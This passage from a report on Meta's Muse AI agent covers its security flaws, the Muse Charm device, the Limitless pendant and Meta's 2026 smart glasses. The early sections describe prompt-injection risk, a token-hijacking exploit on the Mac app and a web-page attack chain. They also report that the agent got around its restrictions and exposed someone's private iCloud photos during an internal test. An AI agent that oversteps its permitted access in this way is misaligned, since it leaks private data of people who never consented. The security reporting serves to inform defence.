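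Hiding passwords doesn't protect the contents of an account that Muse is allowed to read. If the user has connected an email account, the model has to read the messages, and an attacker may want those more than the password. Preventing this theft depends on Sentinel detecting that the data shouldn't leave the machine, or on the user refusing permission. Users who approve harmless requests every day may not read each new one carefully.

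When Meta launched Muse, it opened its bug bounty programme to everyone. It offered outsiders up to $300,000 for a valid report of a security flaw and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Payments of that size suggest that Meta considered such attacks difficult but possible.

### Security problems found in Muse

Some of the problems came to light before the public had access. In the internal posts that Paul saw, one employee described asking the agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. The agent got around its restrictions and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. No attacker was involved, so better defences against prompt injection wouldn't necessarily have prevented the exposure. Other staff were happy with the agent, including one who relied on it throughout a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia.

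Meta didn't comment on the individual incidents. Shah told Paul that the extra work since April had brought Muse up to "the minimum bar we needed", and that nobody could promise it would never make a mistake. Sheasha likewise wrote that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" but that the safety systems should make them rarer and less harmful.

The first widely reported flaw after the launch was in the Mac app. On 21 September the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malicious software already running on a user's Mac could change a hidden setting that controlled where Muse sent speech for transcription. By redirecting the speech, an attacker could capture the token Meta's servers use to verify that a request comes from the user, and then control the agent. In Wardle's demonstration, the hijacked agent revealed the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona.

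Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Meta removed the setting within a day. The attack only worked on a computer that was already infected, which limited the danger. But through Muse, malicious software on a Mac could learn a phone's location without the special permission it would normally need. An agent with access to many accounts and devices can make a small break-in much larger. Columbus also found that companies' security teams had no central way to see what their employees' Muse agents could access, which matters for any plan to sell Meta's wearables to businesses.

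A few days later, Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) described a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. An outside researcher had reported it through the bug bounty programme. It was potentially more serious than the Mac flaw, because the virtual machine holds the user's files and the credentials for every connected service. Meta responded by adding clearer safety warnings to Muse, according to The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026). The warnings may persuade people to connect fewer accounts, but they don't make the virtual machine harder to enter.

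On 24 November, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, reported that researchers at the security firm NebuSec had found a chain of flaws in Muse that could let an attacker access a user's private chats through a single malicious web page. This wasn't necessarily a prompt injection, because a page can attack an agent through faults in its software as well as through hidden instructions. The danger to users is much the same either way, and it is harder to avoid than the one Wardle found. Users can protect themselves from his attack by keeping their Macs free of malicious software, but an agent that compares prices or looks for flights has to open pages that neither it nor its user has seen before.

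## The pendant and the Muse Charm

Himel's plans could build on an existing device. In December 2025, about six months before the memo leaked, Meta bought Limitless, a start-up led by Dan Siroker that already made a pendant.

### Limitless and its recorder

Limitless started in November 2022 with Rewind, a program that recorded a computer's screen and whatever its user said or heard there. According to Asplund's *Why Meta bought Limitless*, Rewind extracted the text from its screen recordings and used language models on the user's machine to make everything searchable. In April 2024 the company renamed itself and moved into hardware with a $99 pendant for meetings, called the Pendant. It sold 10,000 in 24 hours, Entrepreneur reports. The Next Web puts the company's total funding at more than $33 million, from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

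The Pendant clipped to clothing or hung from a lanyard and worked with a companion app, according to TechInformed's *Meta acquires Limitless*. A light came on while it recorded. It combined microphones to favour sound from one direction, a technique called beamforming, so that in a café it picked up the person talking to the wearer more clearly than the background noise. Siroker told The Verge, in an article that circulates as *Limitless ai pendant wearable meetings*, that he built a device even though voice recorders already existed because the product needed good sound from the real world to be more than an AI for video calls.

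In outline, a day's speech went through four stages:

1. The Pendant's recordings went to Limitless's servers, where they joined the user's other data.
2. Software turned the speech into text, in any of more than 100 languages, and marked who had said what. Once the user had labelled 20 seconds of someone's speech, the system recognised that voice in later conversations.
3. The software reduced each conversation to its main points and arranged the day as a list.
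4. The user could look something up, replay the original sound or receive reminders of things people had mentioned.

If a client mentioned a budget of $15,000 and the wearer later remembered it as $50,000, a search for "budget" would bring up the sentence with the client's name beside it. The wearer could then check the replay, since "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike and the transcript might also be wrong. Limitless also opened the archive to other programs through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside data, so a customer could ask ChatGPT or Claude about a conversation from the week before.

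*Meta's latest acquisition suggests hardware plans beyond glasses and headsets* (Engadget) explains that recorders like this became the usual form of AI wearable because they rely on transcribing and summarising speech, which AI models do moderately well. A recorder's mistakes also do less harm than an agent's, because the user can check a wrong summary against the recording, while a wrong booking costs money.

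The move from Rewind to the Pendant reduced customers' privacy. Rewind ran its language models on the customer's computer, while the Pendant uploaded everything it recorded. Limitless's owner would hold those recordings, and Meta became its owner in December 2025.

Siroker set out the terms for existing customers in *Limitless has been acquired by Meta*. Limitless stopped selling the Pendant on 5 December 2025. Existing owners could keep using it and got the Unlimited Plan free, but they had to accept a new privacy policy and terms of service. The desktop and web apps stopped recording, though customers could still open old meetings throughout 2026. Rewind stopped capturing screens and sound on 19 December.

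Customers in Brazil, China, the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom lost service on 5 December, the day Limitless stopped selling the device. They had two weeks to download their transcripts, after which Limitless would permanently delete their accounts. Some had presumably bought the Pendant to build that archive. In his letter, Siroker assured customers in general that their data would "remain safe", which is hard to reconcile with the two-week deadline.

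Siroker promised support for the remaining customers "throughout 2026" and, in the same notice, for "at least another year". Either way, the firm commitment ends in December 2026, the month Meta began selling its own device for taking notes in meetings.

### The pendant in the memo

Meta said the purchase would "accelerate our work to build AI-enabled wearables", according to TechCrunch's *Meta is reportedly developing an AI pendant* (2026). Outlook Business' *Meta Acquires AI-Wearables Start-Up Limitless as it Doubles Down on ‘Personal Superintelligence’* reports that Limitless's engineers and technology went into the wearables organisation at Reality Labs. That is Himel's part of the company, so when he wrote the memo he had people who had already designed, sold and supported a pendant.

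TechCrunch wrote that the new pendant would "presumably" build on Limitless's work, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. The few details in the memo, a possible camera and internal tests from spring 2027, don't establish a connection.

That inference is less certain because the pendant may have a camera, and Limitless built its product around sound. A pendant with a camera could answer questions about what the wearer was looking at, as Meta's glasses do, and with Hatch it could act on the answers. Limitless's experience with microphones, transcripts and speaker recognition would still be useful, but the pendant could be very different from the product Meta bought.

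### What the Muse Charm is

On 23 September 2026, at Connect, Zuckerberg unexpectedly showed the Muse Charm, a small device for the Muse agent. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Debuts Dedicated ‘Charm’ Device for Using Muse AI* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, compares it to a Tamagotchi, the 1990s digital pet, and says it runs a new operating system. Meta opened orders on 1 December and released the device two days later (MacRumors, quoted in Tsai, *Muse Charm*, 2026).

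The price, battery life and connections in the table come from Meta's product page. The other details come from TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026) and Sunil's *Meta launches $299 Muse Charm AI pendant as Zuckerberg expands wearables push* (2026).

| Feature | Muse Charm | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $299 | Meta |
| Battery life | Up to 24 hours | Meta |
| Connections | Verizon 5G, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth | Meta |
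| Included service | 12 months of cellular data | Meta |
| Screen | OLED touchscreen of about 2 inches | TechSpot |
| Cameras | 5 megapixels at the front, 9 at the back | Sunil |
| Security | Fingerprint sensor | TechSpot |
| Protection | IP54: withstands dust and splashes but not submersion | TechSpot |

The screen mainly shows the agent's character, and the owner chooses its name, look and voice. The owner controls the Charm mostly by voice, by pressing a button on the side, speaking, and then hearing or seeing the reply. According to Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026), the fingerprint sensor wakes the agent, so the sensor is probably built into the button. A fingerprint check is valuable on a device this small because, without one, a stranger who found a lost Charm might be able to give orders to an agent with access to the owner's email and money.

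Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so the Charm serves mostly as a microphone, camera and screen for it. That is how a device the size of a stopwatch can offer all of Muse. It also means the Charm probably can't do much without Wi-Fi or a mobile signal.

At launch, Meta sold the Charm only in the United States. Customers can order one by asking the Muse agent to buy it, as Bell explains in *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299* (2026), or go to one of Meta's own shops. To set it up, the owner needs an iPhone or Android phone and two apps, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s $299 Muse Charm can leave your phone behind after setup* (2026), although Meta advertises the device as a way to leave the phone behind.

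After the first year, the owner has to pay for cellular service, and TechSpot found no price for it. Without the service, the Charm would presumably still work over Wi-Fi, but it would lose most of its advantage outside the home. Before the launch, The Information's *Meta Bets on $300 Muse Charm to Boost AI Hardware Business* reported that Meta planned to offer subsidies to buyers. The free year of service may be all or part of that subsidy.

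Meta said the Charm's microphone and cameras are not always on and that it won't record proactively, according to Sunil. The owner starts the cameras by voice or by tapping the screen. This approach to recording is the clearest difference from the Limitless Pendant, which its maker sold as a way to remember everything the wearer said through the day.

A single recording can still be long. Meta's product page shows the Charm taking live notes in a meeting, which requires it to listen from beginning to end. TechSpot noted that Meta hadn't said how long it keeps the audio. This is a significant gap because the audio of a business meeting may be more sensitive than anything else the owner gives Muse.

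The battery figures also reflect the difference in purpose. Siroker claimed 100 hours for the Pendant in 2024, although Limitless later promised only "all-day" life on its product page. The Charm's 24 hours is far less than Siroker's figure, but the Charm has to power a screen, two cameras and a 5G radio. Its battery life is also three times the eight hours of the glasses Meta launched in June.

### What the Charm adds to the phone app

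Cool Hunting's writer interviewed the Charm's designers, then received one around 30 November and carried it to see whether it could be useful "without being handed our data". The article came out three days later, which gave the writer enough time to judge how the object feels in the hand but not to learn whether an agent can handle errands reliably for a month.

The test is demanding because most of an agent's value comes from the accounts it can use, as Meta's own examples show. For each example, the next table lists what Muse would need to know and what the Charm would add for someone who already has the Muse app. The second and third columns are inferences from how Muse works.

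| Meta's example | What Muse needs | What the Charm adds |
|---|---|---|
| Notes taken in a meeting | The sound of the meeting | A separate recorder, so the phone stays free |
| A warning of a rainy weekend, with an offer to find something indoors | The owner's location | Little beyond a second place to see the warning |
| A cheaper flight to Rome, with an offer to book it | The trip details, and a way to pay | A quicker alert, on a smaller screen |
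| A reminder to leave for a birthday party and bring the cake | A calendar, or a conversation about the party | A reminder that arrives even if the phone is at home |

Only the first works well without access to personal accounts, and Limitless had already shown that people would pay for it. In the other cases the main gain is convenience, because the owner presses one button instead of taking out a phone, unlocking it and opening an app. The few seconds saved each time could matter to someone who asks Muse for things all day, but hardly to an occasional user.

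The Charm can't fix faults in the agent. If Muse still stops watching for tickets after about 15 minutes, as it did for one Meta employee before the launch, the promised alert about the flight to Rome will fail on the Charm as it does on the phone. Amazon's block presumably applies on either device too.

Approving purchases could be harder on the Charm than on a phone, which can show the whole booking at once. On the Charm's 2-inch screen, the owner would have to scroll through the details or listen to Muse read them out, and people in a hurry may do neither. This hardly matters for a $12 taxi, but for a flight it would be sensible to wait and check the booking on a phone.

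### Whether the Charm is the memo's pendant

Several details suggest that the Muse Charm is connected to the pendant. Sunil calls the Charm an "AI pendant" in the headline, and it has cameras, which Himel's pendant might also have. It takes notes on conversations, which was the Limitless Pendant's purpose. It also runs Muse, the agent the memo called Hatch.

The dates are the best argument against the pendant and the Charm being the same project. Himel expected the first internal tests of the pendant in spring 2027. Zuckerberg showed the Charm in September 2026, less than four months after the memo leaked, and Meta was selling it before spring 2027 began. If the two were one project, Meta must have finished the device before its staff were due to start testing it. Companies do bring products forward, but rarely by that much. The Charm was also very likely in development by May, when an executive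 planning to release it that year would have had no reason to schedule the first tests for 2027.

The Charm also has a different origin from Himel's pendant, which was an item on a roadmap with a date for testing. Bloomberg traced the Charm to Meta's Superintelligence group and a new design lab under Alan Dye, who used to lead interface design at Apple. Dye joined Meta as chief design officer about a year before the Charm went on sale. Billy Sorrentino, another designer from Apple, runs the lab, called the Future Design Studio. It aims to stay below 20 designers, and its first recruits started only in February 2026. According to Cool Hunting, the Charm "did not begin as a brief" but grew from a 3D-printed experiment, which the team turned into a product in under a year.

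That story deserves some caution because it comes from the designers themselves, in an interview arranged around the launch, and a product that grew out of an experiment makes a better story than one a manager ordered. Sorrentino also said that nothing the studio does can happen without a "deep, deep, deep partnership" with the engineering and intelligence teams. Some of those engineers could have come from Himel's organisation or from Limitless.

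The memo didn't describe the pendant's shape, so the Muse Charm's shape can't show whether they are the same device. The title of Meta's product page calls the Charm "pocketable", and Meta sells cases and straps that fasten it to a bag or a set of keys. It would count as a pendant by most definitions if worn on a strap across the chest, but not if carried in a pocket, where its cameras would be blocked.

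Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026) introduces the Charm as "the first physical device that helps you talk to your Muse". That wording leaves open whether a pendant will follow, too.

The Charm and the memo's pendant probably began as separate projects, but it is much less certain that both still exist. Meta would have little reason to sell two small devices that hang from a person's clothes, listen to meetings and connect to the same agent, unless they differed significantly. The pendant could, for instance, complement the Charm by listening continuously and having no screen. Meta could also have dropped the pendant once the Charm was ready, or merged Himel's work into a later version of the Charm.

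### The failures of Humane and Friend

After the Limitless sale, Asplund wrote that the AI pendant category had "collapsed", citing the fates of Humane, Friend and Limitless itself. Asplund expected glasses and earbuds to absorb the functions of devices worn on the chest or neck.

Humane released its AI Pin in 2024 at $699. Reviews were harsh, and within a year the company had sold its assets to HP for $116 million. Friend, founded by Avi Schiffmann, made a pendant that listened continuously to the wearer's conversations. The company spent more than $1 million on subway advertisements, according to The Next Web, while Asplund puts its sales at $348,000. Friend turned to a web chatbot in October 2025. Entrepreneur still described the pendant as a work in progress in June 2026, but by December Sunil listed it among discontinued devices.

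TechCrunch offered three possible reasons for such failures: privacy worries, tone-deaf marketing, and products that "just weren't that useful". The Next Web chose the last, arguing that neither device did enough to justify wearing another gadget. Limitless's history supports this explanation. Its Pendant raised the same privacy worries as Friend's, but it had one simple use, and thousands of people bought it on the first day. It left the market because Meta bought the company and stopped selling it, so it is weaker evidence of a collapse than the other two.

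The Charm costs less than half as much as the AI Pin, and its owner decides when it listens, which answers part of the objection to Friend. Its main advantage over both is that it comes with an agent people already use. Meta said in December that Muse had more than 10 million monthly active users, according to Sunil, and anyone who buys a Charm through the agent has already tried the agent. Humane had to sell customers on a new device and a new assistant at once.

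But the existing app is also the strongest reason not to buy a Charm. A Muse user can already ask the agent to do almost anything on a phone, at no extra cost. Experts quoted in Sunil's article doubted that people would buy a new kind of device when their phones and glasses could do the same work. Humane faced this problem in 2024, and phones have become stronger competitors since, partly because Meta put Muse on them.

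Trust may also be a bigger problem for Meta than it was for two start-ups that few people had heard of. Cool Hunting reports that the designers tried to win over people who are wary of Meta. A button that starts the recording helps, but it doesn't fix the security flaws that researchers found in Muse in the autumn, and it is still unclear how long Meta keeps the audio.

The Charm does not have to earn much to be worth making. If 1% of Muse's monthly users bought one, Meta would take in about $30 million, a little over half of what Reality Labs lost on an average day in 2025. The Information reported that Meta's broader aim was to energise the hardware business and attract people to Muse. Selling the device through Muse is an odd way to attract them, since it reaches people who already have the agent, but the shops may bring in new users.

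### Rival devices and Meta's next ones

Most accounts of the Charm mention OpenAI as the competitor. OpenAI bought io Products, a company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion. According to The Decoder, more than 200 people at OpenAI were reportedly working on a family of AI devices in the spring of 2026, including a smart speaker for $200 to $300 and possibly a smartphone. Meta reached the market first with the Charm. Being first has helped little in this category so far, as Humane found, but it gives Meta some months of evidence about what people use such a device for.

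Samsung showed a concept called the AI OLED Pendant at CES in January 2026. Like the Charm, it has a small OLED screen and takes voice commands, but it hangs around the neck. Samsung's Won-joon Choi has said the company is interested in devices that people wear rather than carry. The Charm falls between those two categories.

Meta is competing with Apple over the phone. According to Sunil's summary, CNBC described the Charm as Zuckerberg's latest attempt to rely less on the companies that control app stores. Muse reached most of its users through those stores, and Apple and Google could change the rules for agents at any time. The Charm's own operating system and 5G connection give Meta a way around both companies, although for now every Charm needs an iPhone or Android phone for setup.

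Siegler (2026), in *Third Time's a Muse Charm*, places the device in a long line of efforts to escape the iPhone. The first was the HTC First of 2013, a phone built around Facebook, which flopped. Meta then turned to virtual reality. It bought the headset maker Oculus for $2 billion in 2014 and went on to spend more than $100 billion without making the metaverse popular. The Charm is a far smaller bet than either. People can use it without giving up their phones or entering a virtual world, and if it fails, Meta will still have the agent.

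On 3 December, Levytam (2026) reported in *Meta Eyes Phone-Like Hardware and Revisits Smartwatch Plans* that Meta was already exploring larger handheld devices and watches for Muse as possible next products, but had not committed to a launch in 2027. The Next Web had mentioned a planned Meta smartwatch, code-named Malibu 2, in May.

Either product would address a weakness of the Charm. A watch stays on the wrist, so it is harder to lose and quicker to reach than something in a pocket. A larger handheld could show a complete booking before the owner approved it. But with a bigger screen, two cameras and a 5G connection, the handheld would be very close to a phone, and Meta would have to persuade people to carry both or replace their phone.

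## The glasses in the memo and the glasses Meta released

Himel's plans for glasses were far more specific than his plans for the pendant. Engadget and heise list six code names from the memo. Modelo was planned for as early as June 2026, Luna and RBM2 Refresh for that autumn, and Mojito VIP for December. Artemis and SSG were prototypes with no release date. Engadget wrote that Meta was already testing them, but Gizmodo wrote that the tests would take place in the autumn.

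In May, Schoon guessed at the meaning of RBM2 Refresh and called the other code names "largely a mystery". Six months later, three of the four code names with dates have a plausible matching product. In the table, "confirmed" means that reporters with inside sources tied the code name to a description and Meta then released a product that fits it. "Likely" means that the match is inferred from dates, names and features.

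| Code name | Planned date | Product | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelo | June 2026 | Meta Glasses, launched on 23 June | Likely |
| Luna | Autumn 2026 | Ray-Ban Meta Audio, shown on 23 September | Confirmed |
| RBM2 Refresh | Autumn 2026 | Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3), shown on 23 September | Likely |
| Mojito VIP | December 2026 | None identified by 5 December | Unknown |
| Artemis | None | None; probably augmented reality glasses | Unknown |
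| SSG | None | None; a supersensing prototype | Unknown |

### How firm the matches are

The evidence is strongest for Luna. The Information's *Meta to Launch Camera-Free Smart Glasses Amid Mounting Privacy Concerns* reported in September, citing people familiar with the matter, that Meta would release a camera-free pair in the autumn, code-named Luna internally. Meta then showed the Ray-Ban Meta Audio at Connect. It was the company's first pair without a camera, so there is no other candidate.

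Modelo probably became Meta Glasses, which Meta launched under its own brand in the month given in the memo. The line also fits Himel's wish to sell glasses beyond the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. Meta's launch post doesn't mention the code name.

RBM2 almost certainly stands for the second generation of Ray-Ban Meta, and both Schoon and Gizmodo expected an update to those glasses. Meta sells the new pair as a third generation, although the code name suggests a revised second. The hardware fits the code name quite well, since the Gen 3 glasses have the same camera as the Gen 2 in a slimmer frame, with one more microphone and about one more hour of battery life.

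It is still unclear what happened to Mojito VIP. The Muse Charm was the only new Meta wearable known to have gone on sale in the first days of December, but the accounts of the memo all list Mojito VIP among the glasses. Meta might still release the glasses before the end of the month, or it might have delayed or cancelled them. It might also have sold them earlier under another name, since it released several special editions in the autumn. Any of these outcomes would be consistent with Engadget's wording, "up to four" new models.

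### The new range

The next table compares the main models that Meta launched in 2026. The details of the first model come from Meta's launch post, and the rest come from two 2026 Android Authority articles by Akshay Gangwar, *Meta's newest smart glasses are its most affordable ones yet* and *Meta's newest smart glasses ditch the camera to avoid the 'pervert-glasses' tag*.

| Model | Starting price | On sale from | Camera | Battery life |
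|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Glasses | $299 | 23 June | Yes | More than 8 hours |
| Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) | $449 | September | 12 megapixels, 3K video | Up to 9 hours |
| Ray-Ban Meta Audio | $349 | 13 October | None | 12 hours of listening |
| Meta Adventurer with plug-in case | $249 | 23 October | Yes | No figure given |

Meta launched the June line with three frames: the rectangular Adventurer, the bolder Fury and a slim oval designed with Kylie Jenner, which costs $399. They came in 26 styles, counting the different colours and lenses. A button on the frame starts the assistant, and the foldable case holds up to 40 more hours of charge. These were the first Meta glasses to launch with Muse Spark. Meta also extended live translation to 20 languages and promised spoken walking directions.

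The Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) is a modest improvement on the Gen 2 and costs $70 more than the earlier model's $379 starting price. *Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3 hands-on* (Bell, 2026) mentions both the longer battery life and the price rise in its headline. The new glasses come in three frames (Wayfarer, Aviator and the cat-eye Zena) and have arm tips that an optician can adjust. Video with spatial sound comes with a later update.

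By contrast, the $249 Adventurer is $50 cheaper and comes with a plug-in case. If that case has no battery, that would explain some of the lower price, since the case for the June glasses could recharge them several times.

In June, Dotson noted that Meta Glasses cost about $80 less than the Ray-Ban line. By the end of October, the cheapest Meta-branded pair cost $200 less than the newest Ray-Ban pair with a camera.

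### What removing the camera saves

The Ray-Ban Meta Audio weighs 43 grams, against 51.5 to 53.8 grams for the models with cameras. It is lighter by roughly 9 to 11 grams, or between a sixth and a fifth, which someone who wears glasses all day would notice. Part of the difference comes from the frames, because the Audio has different ones, called Clubmaster and Burbank. But a camera also adds weight through the other parts it needs, such as the light that warns people of a recording, the wiring, and the storage for videos.

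It is harder to tell how much money Meta saves. The Audio costs $100 less than the Gen 3, but that gap is not a reliable measure of the camera's price. Meta Glasses, Meta's own brand, have a camera and cost $50 less than the Audio, and the cheapest Adventurer costs $100 less. The Ray-Ban name and frame evidently add more to the price than the camera does.

The battery figures aren't directly comparable either. The twelve-hour figure is for listening to sound from a phone, which uses little power. Meta's figure of up to nine hours for the Gen 3 is for general use, which may include taking pictures.

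The Audio is lighter, but the wearer can't take photos or videos, or ask about something they're looking at without describing it, such as a plant they want to identify. They can still take calls, listen to music and ask the assistant questions aloud, which is most of what some people do with the glasses anyway. Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* is by an analyst who owns a pair with a camera and mostly uses it for podcasts.

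Commentators disagree about why Meta dropped the camera. Pero (2026), in *Meta’s Smart Glasses PR Cleanup Campaign Is in Full Swing*, called the timing "conspicuous" and took the glasses as a sign that the company was finally responding to the public backlash against its cameras. Techsponential's analyst thinks Meta began work on them well before the backlash and simply wanted a lighter and cheaper product. The memo gives this second view some support, because Luna was already on Himel's schedule in May, and a company can't design, test and manufacture new glasses in the four months between May and September. Privacy could still have shaped how Meta presented the product. Fried reported that the glasses were meant for people put off by a camera's cost and "potential creepiness".

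### Why batteries and heat limit glasses

A phone can hold a large battery and spread its heat over its glass and metal body, but glasses have to fit the battery into the arms, and their electronics give off heat beside the wearer's temples.

The battery runs down much faster when the AI runs continuously. CGMagazine's *Meta Connect 2025 Showcases Three New AI Glasses Built for Everyday Use* gives the Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 2) up to eight hours of mixed use, but adds that Meta admitted people could use live AI for only an hour or two. In live AI mode, the assistant follows what the wearer sees and hears without waiting for separate questions. Draining an eight-hour battery in one or two hours means the glasses draw four to eight times as much power as they do on average in mixed use.

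Almost all of that power turns into heat, so the frame also has to shed four to eight times as much heat. A larger battery would extend the running time, but it would add weight and wouldn't lower the temperature. Engineers can instead make the glasses take fewer pictures or send less data, or build more efficient chips. SSG, which would keep its cameras on for hours, would run into this problem sooner than any other pair on Himel's list.

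Moving parts out of the glasses also makes them lighter. The VR Glasses that Meta previewed at Connect weigh only about 100 grams because their processor, battery and storage are in a puck that clips to a pocket, as Horaczek (2026) explains in *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses will weigh less than a stick of butter*. That is very light for a virtual reality headset, but about twice the weight of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, and the wearer also has to carry the puck. Few people would accept that for ordinary glasses that they wear all day without thinking about them.

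### What a display adds

The Meta Ray-Ban Display was on sale before the memo, and none of the code names clearly refers to it, but it is the best guide to how much a screen adds to the price of glasses. The Source's *EssilorLuxottica And Meta Announce New Products At Meta Connect* gives the Display's starting price at its September 2025 launch as $799. That is more than twice the $379 price of the Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 2), which Meta announced alongside it, though part of the difference pays for the Display's wristband.

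In glasses of this kind, a tiny projector in the frame sends light into the lens, which directs it towards the eye. Meta put the display in the right lens only. The wearer can read a message, follow a map or check a photo before sending it, none of which works well through a speaker. A written answer is also private, and the wearer can skim it instead of waiting for a spoken one to finish.

The display needs power and room, so Meta developed very narrow batteries in steel cases to keep the arms thin, made the hinges of titanium to reduce weight, and gave the frame a taller, squarer shape than the Wayfarer it resembles. Meta also used the batteries in the Oakley Meta HSTN and the Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 2), which helped bring those glasses up to eight hours of use.

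The lenses are a harder problem. Ordinary smart glasses can take almost any prescription because the lens has no other function. Meta Glasses, for example, accept powers from -12 to +2.25. The Display supports only a single prescription within a fairly narrow range, according to Techsponential's analyst. The analyst needs progressive lenses, which correct for several distances at once, and so has left a pair mostly in a drawer. Many people who need glasses all day are over 45 and in the same position.

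Short supply also limited sales. The Display was sold out for nearly all of its first year. Meta had planned to sell it abroad from early 2026, but in September *Meta Ray-Ban Display finally coming to the UK and Europe* (Henderson, 2026) gave October as the new date. Meta said at Connect that production was catching up with demand and that it would start selling the Display online. The company announced no new hardware for the glasses.

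### Display glasses and augmented reality

Artemis would be a pair of augmented reality glasses, which make images appear fixed in place in the wearer's surroundings. The Display shows a small flat image that stays in the same part of the wearer's view wherever they turn. If a wearer asks for directions, the Display can show a map with an arrow on it, while augmented reality glasses could make the arrow appear on the pavement and keep it there as the wearer walks past.

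Keeping an arrow on the pavement requires several things that a floating map doesn't:

- sensors that follow the wearer's head and map the surroundings, many times a second;
- a processor that redraws the image at once for each new position, since even a short delay makes the arrow slide about;
- a display for each eye, so that the arrow appears at the right distance;
- a wide enough image that the arrow doesn't vanish when the wearer looks slightly to one side.

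All of these use power for as long as the image is visible, which makes the battery and heat problems worse. Like the VR Glasses, Meta's earlier Orion prototype dealt with this by moving some of the work to a separate puck. Orion also came with a wristband.

Heise guesses that Artemis is a pair of augmented reality glasses, and a report by Mark Gurman of Bloomberg from before the memo is better evidence for this. The report, which Tom's Guide summarises in *No, not Orion*, used the same code name and described Artemis as a lighter, more advanced version of Orion that would come out in 2027. In accounts of the memo, Artemis is in testing and has no release date. This neither supports nor rules out 2027, though projects this difficult are often delayed.

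The VR Glasses use passthrough, in which cameras film the surroundings and screens in front of the eyes show the video with virtual objects added. Wearers of augmented reality glasses like Orion see the room directly through the lenses. This distinguishes the VR Glasses from Artemis, though the two might be confused because the VR Glasses are thin, are due in spring 2027 and mix virtual objects with the real room. Himel expects the difference to matter less over time, and told Fried at Connect that he could see "VR and AR converging into glasses" sooner than before.

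### Why Meta wanted its own brand

According to Road to VR, Himel wanted more brands, more styles and more variants. Part of the reason is that a billion people will carry nearly identical phones, but glasses have to suit each wearer's face and taste. A customer who dislikes the look of a Wayfarer won't buy one for its microphones. By September, Android Central had published *Meta now has over 100 different AI glasses styles*.

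Having its own brand also lets Meta sell lower-priced glasses without making Ray-Ban look cheap. The $249 Adventurer is affordable for people who would never spend $449 on glasses with an assistant, and Himel needed many new buyers to reach his sales target for the second half of the year. Meta can work directly with celebrities too, as it did with Kylie Jenner in June and with the singer LISA on Adventurer and Capri frames released in the autumn, starting at $399.

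The drawback is the Meta name. Pero (2026), in *Meta Thinks 'Social Learning' Can Fix Smart Glasses' Privacy Problems*, argued that Ray-Ban had been so valuable to Meta partly because nearly everyone is comfortable with the brand, which is not true of Meta. People asked to wear a camera on their faces, or to sit opposite one, have good reason to care who made it. Pero was disappointed that Meta, which had a larger role in designing the June glasses, hadn't added a camera cover or made the recording light harder to disable.

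Meta continued to work with EssilorLuxottica. It launched the June glasses in partnership with the company, which developed the lens options. Customers can buy them at LensCrafters and Sunglass Hut, which EssilorLuxottica owns. In September, Ray-Ban also got the most expensive new pair and the only one without a camera.

Meta's bargaining position has changed. When every pair carried a Ray-Ban or Oakley logo, Meta couldn't have sold glasses without its partner's permission to use the name. Now it has a line that customers know by Meta's name, and well before the current agreement ends in 2030 it will know how much the Ray-Ban logo adds to sales. EssilorLuxottica would still be hard to replace, since Meta has neither the lens factories nor thousands of opticians. EssilorLuxottica risks losing some Ray-Ban buyers to the cheaper line, though it presumably earns something from those sales as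 well. Meta didn't explain in its launch post how the two companies divide the money.

### The Muse agent on glasses

At Connect, Meta previewed the agent running on its glasses, as Himel had planned. The example in Shanklin (2026), *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses*, is someone who has the agent book a flight while jogging. Zuckerberg told the audience that "if you're not wearing glasses", the Charm would be by far the fastest way to talk to Muse, so he evidently considers glasses faster still. Glasses are already on the wearer's face, so the wearer doesn't have to reach into a pocket.

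Meta declined to give a date, and a release on the glasses was still unconfirmed in early December. Owners could use the Muse Spark model only through the ordinary assistant.

There are good reasons to be slow about it. Most of Meta's glasses have no screen, so approving a purchase on them would be even harder than on the Charm's small one. A jogger, for example, would have to check a booking by ear, in traffic. The Display could show the details as text, and the wearer could confirm silently with its wristband. On the other models, as on the Charm, the final approval is best left to the phone.

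The camera-free glasses would at least rule out prompt injection through posters and menus, though not through web pages or emails.

Meta is also preparing a system for its glasses called Private Processing, which Fried compares to Apple's Private Cloud Compute. It should protect a wearer's data while Meta's servers process it. That protection would be worth having from launch for an agent with access to email and payment accounts.

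### Google, Samsung and Apple

Meta had little serious competition when Himel wrote his memo, but on 13 November Samsung opened pre-orders for its Intelligent Eyewear, for release in December. Samsung developed the glasses with Google and sells them with the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster. Hall (2026), in *Samsung finally announces prices and dates for its Ray-Ban-rivalling smart glasses*, reports more than 30 designs and prices from $395, in the United States and South Korea.

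That price puts Samsung's glasses between the Ray-Ban Meta Audio and the Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3), and well above Meta's own brand. Meta has about three times as many styles as Samsung, and it launched its June glasses in 17 countries. Samsung copied the most successful part of Meta's strategy, which was to put the names of experienced eyewear companies on the frames.

Software may matter more than the frames. Techsponential's analyst says Meta's models are competitive but points out that Google and Apple can tie an assistant to the rest of their products. Google's assistant can draw on the maps, calendar and email that many people already use, on a phone that runs Google's own operating system, while Meta has to ask for access to each of those services. Google is also working on glasses with XREAL, which specialises in displays.

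Apple has yet to show any glasses. In May, heise reported that Apple was said to be preparing them for 2027, and in September Techsponential still described Apple's work as "behind closed doors". If Apple does launch in 2027, Meta will have been selling glasses for six years, starting with the first pair it made with Ray-Ban in 2021, and may also have Artemis to compete with Apple's glasses.

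## Continuous sensing and the privacy of people nearby

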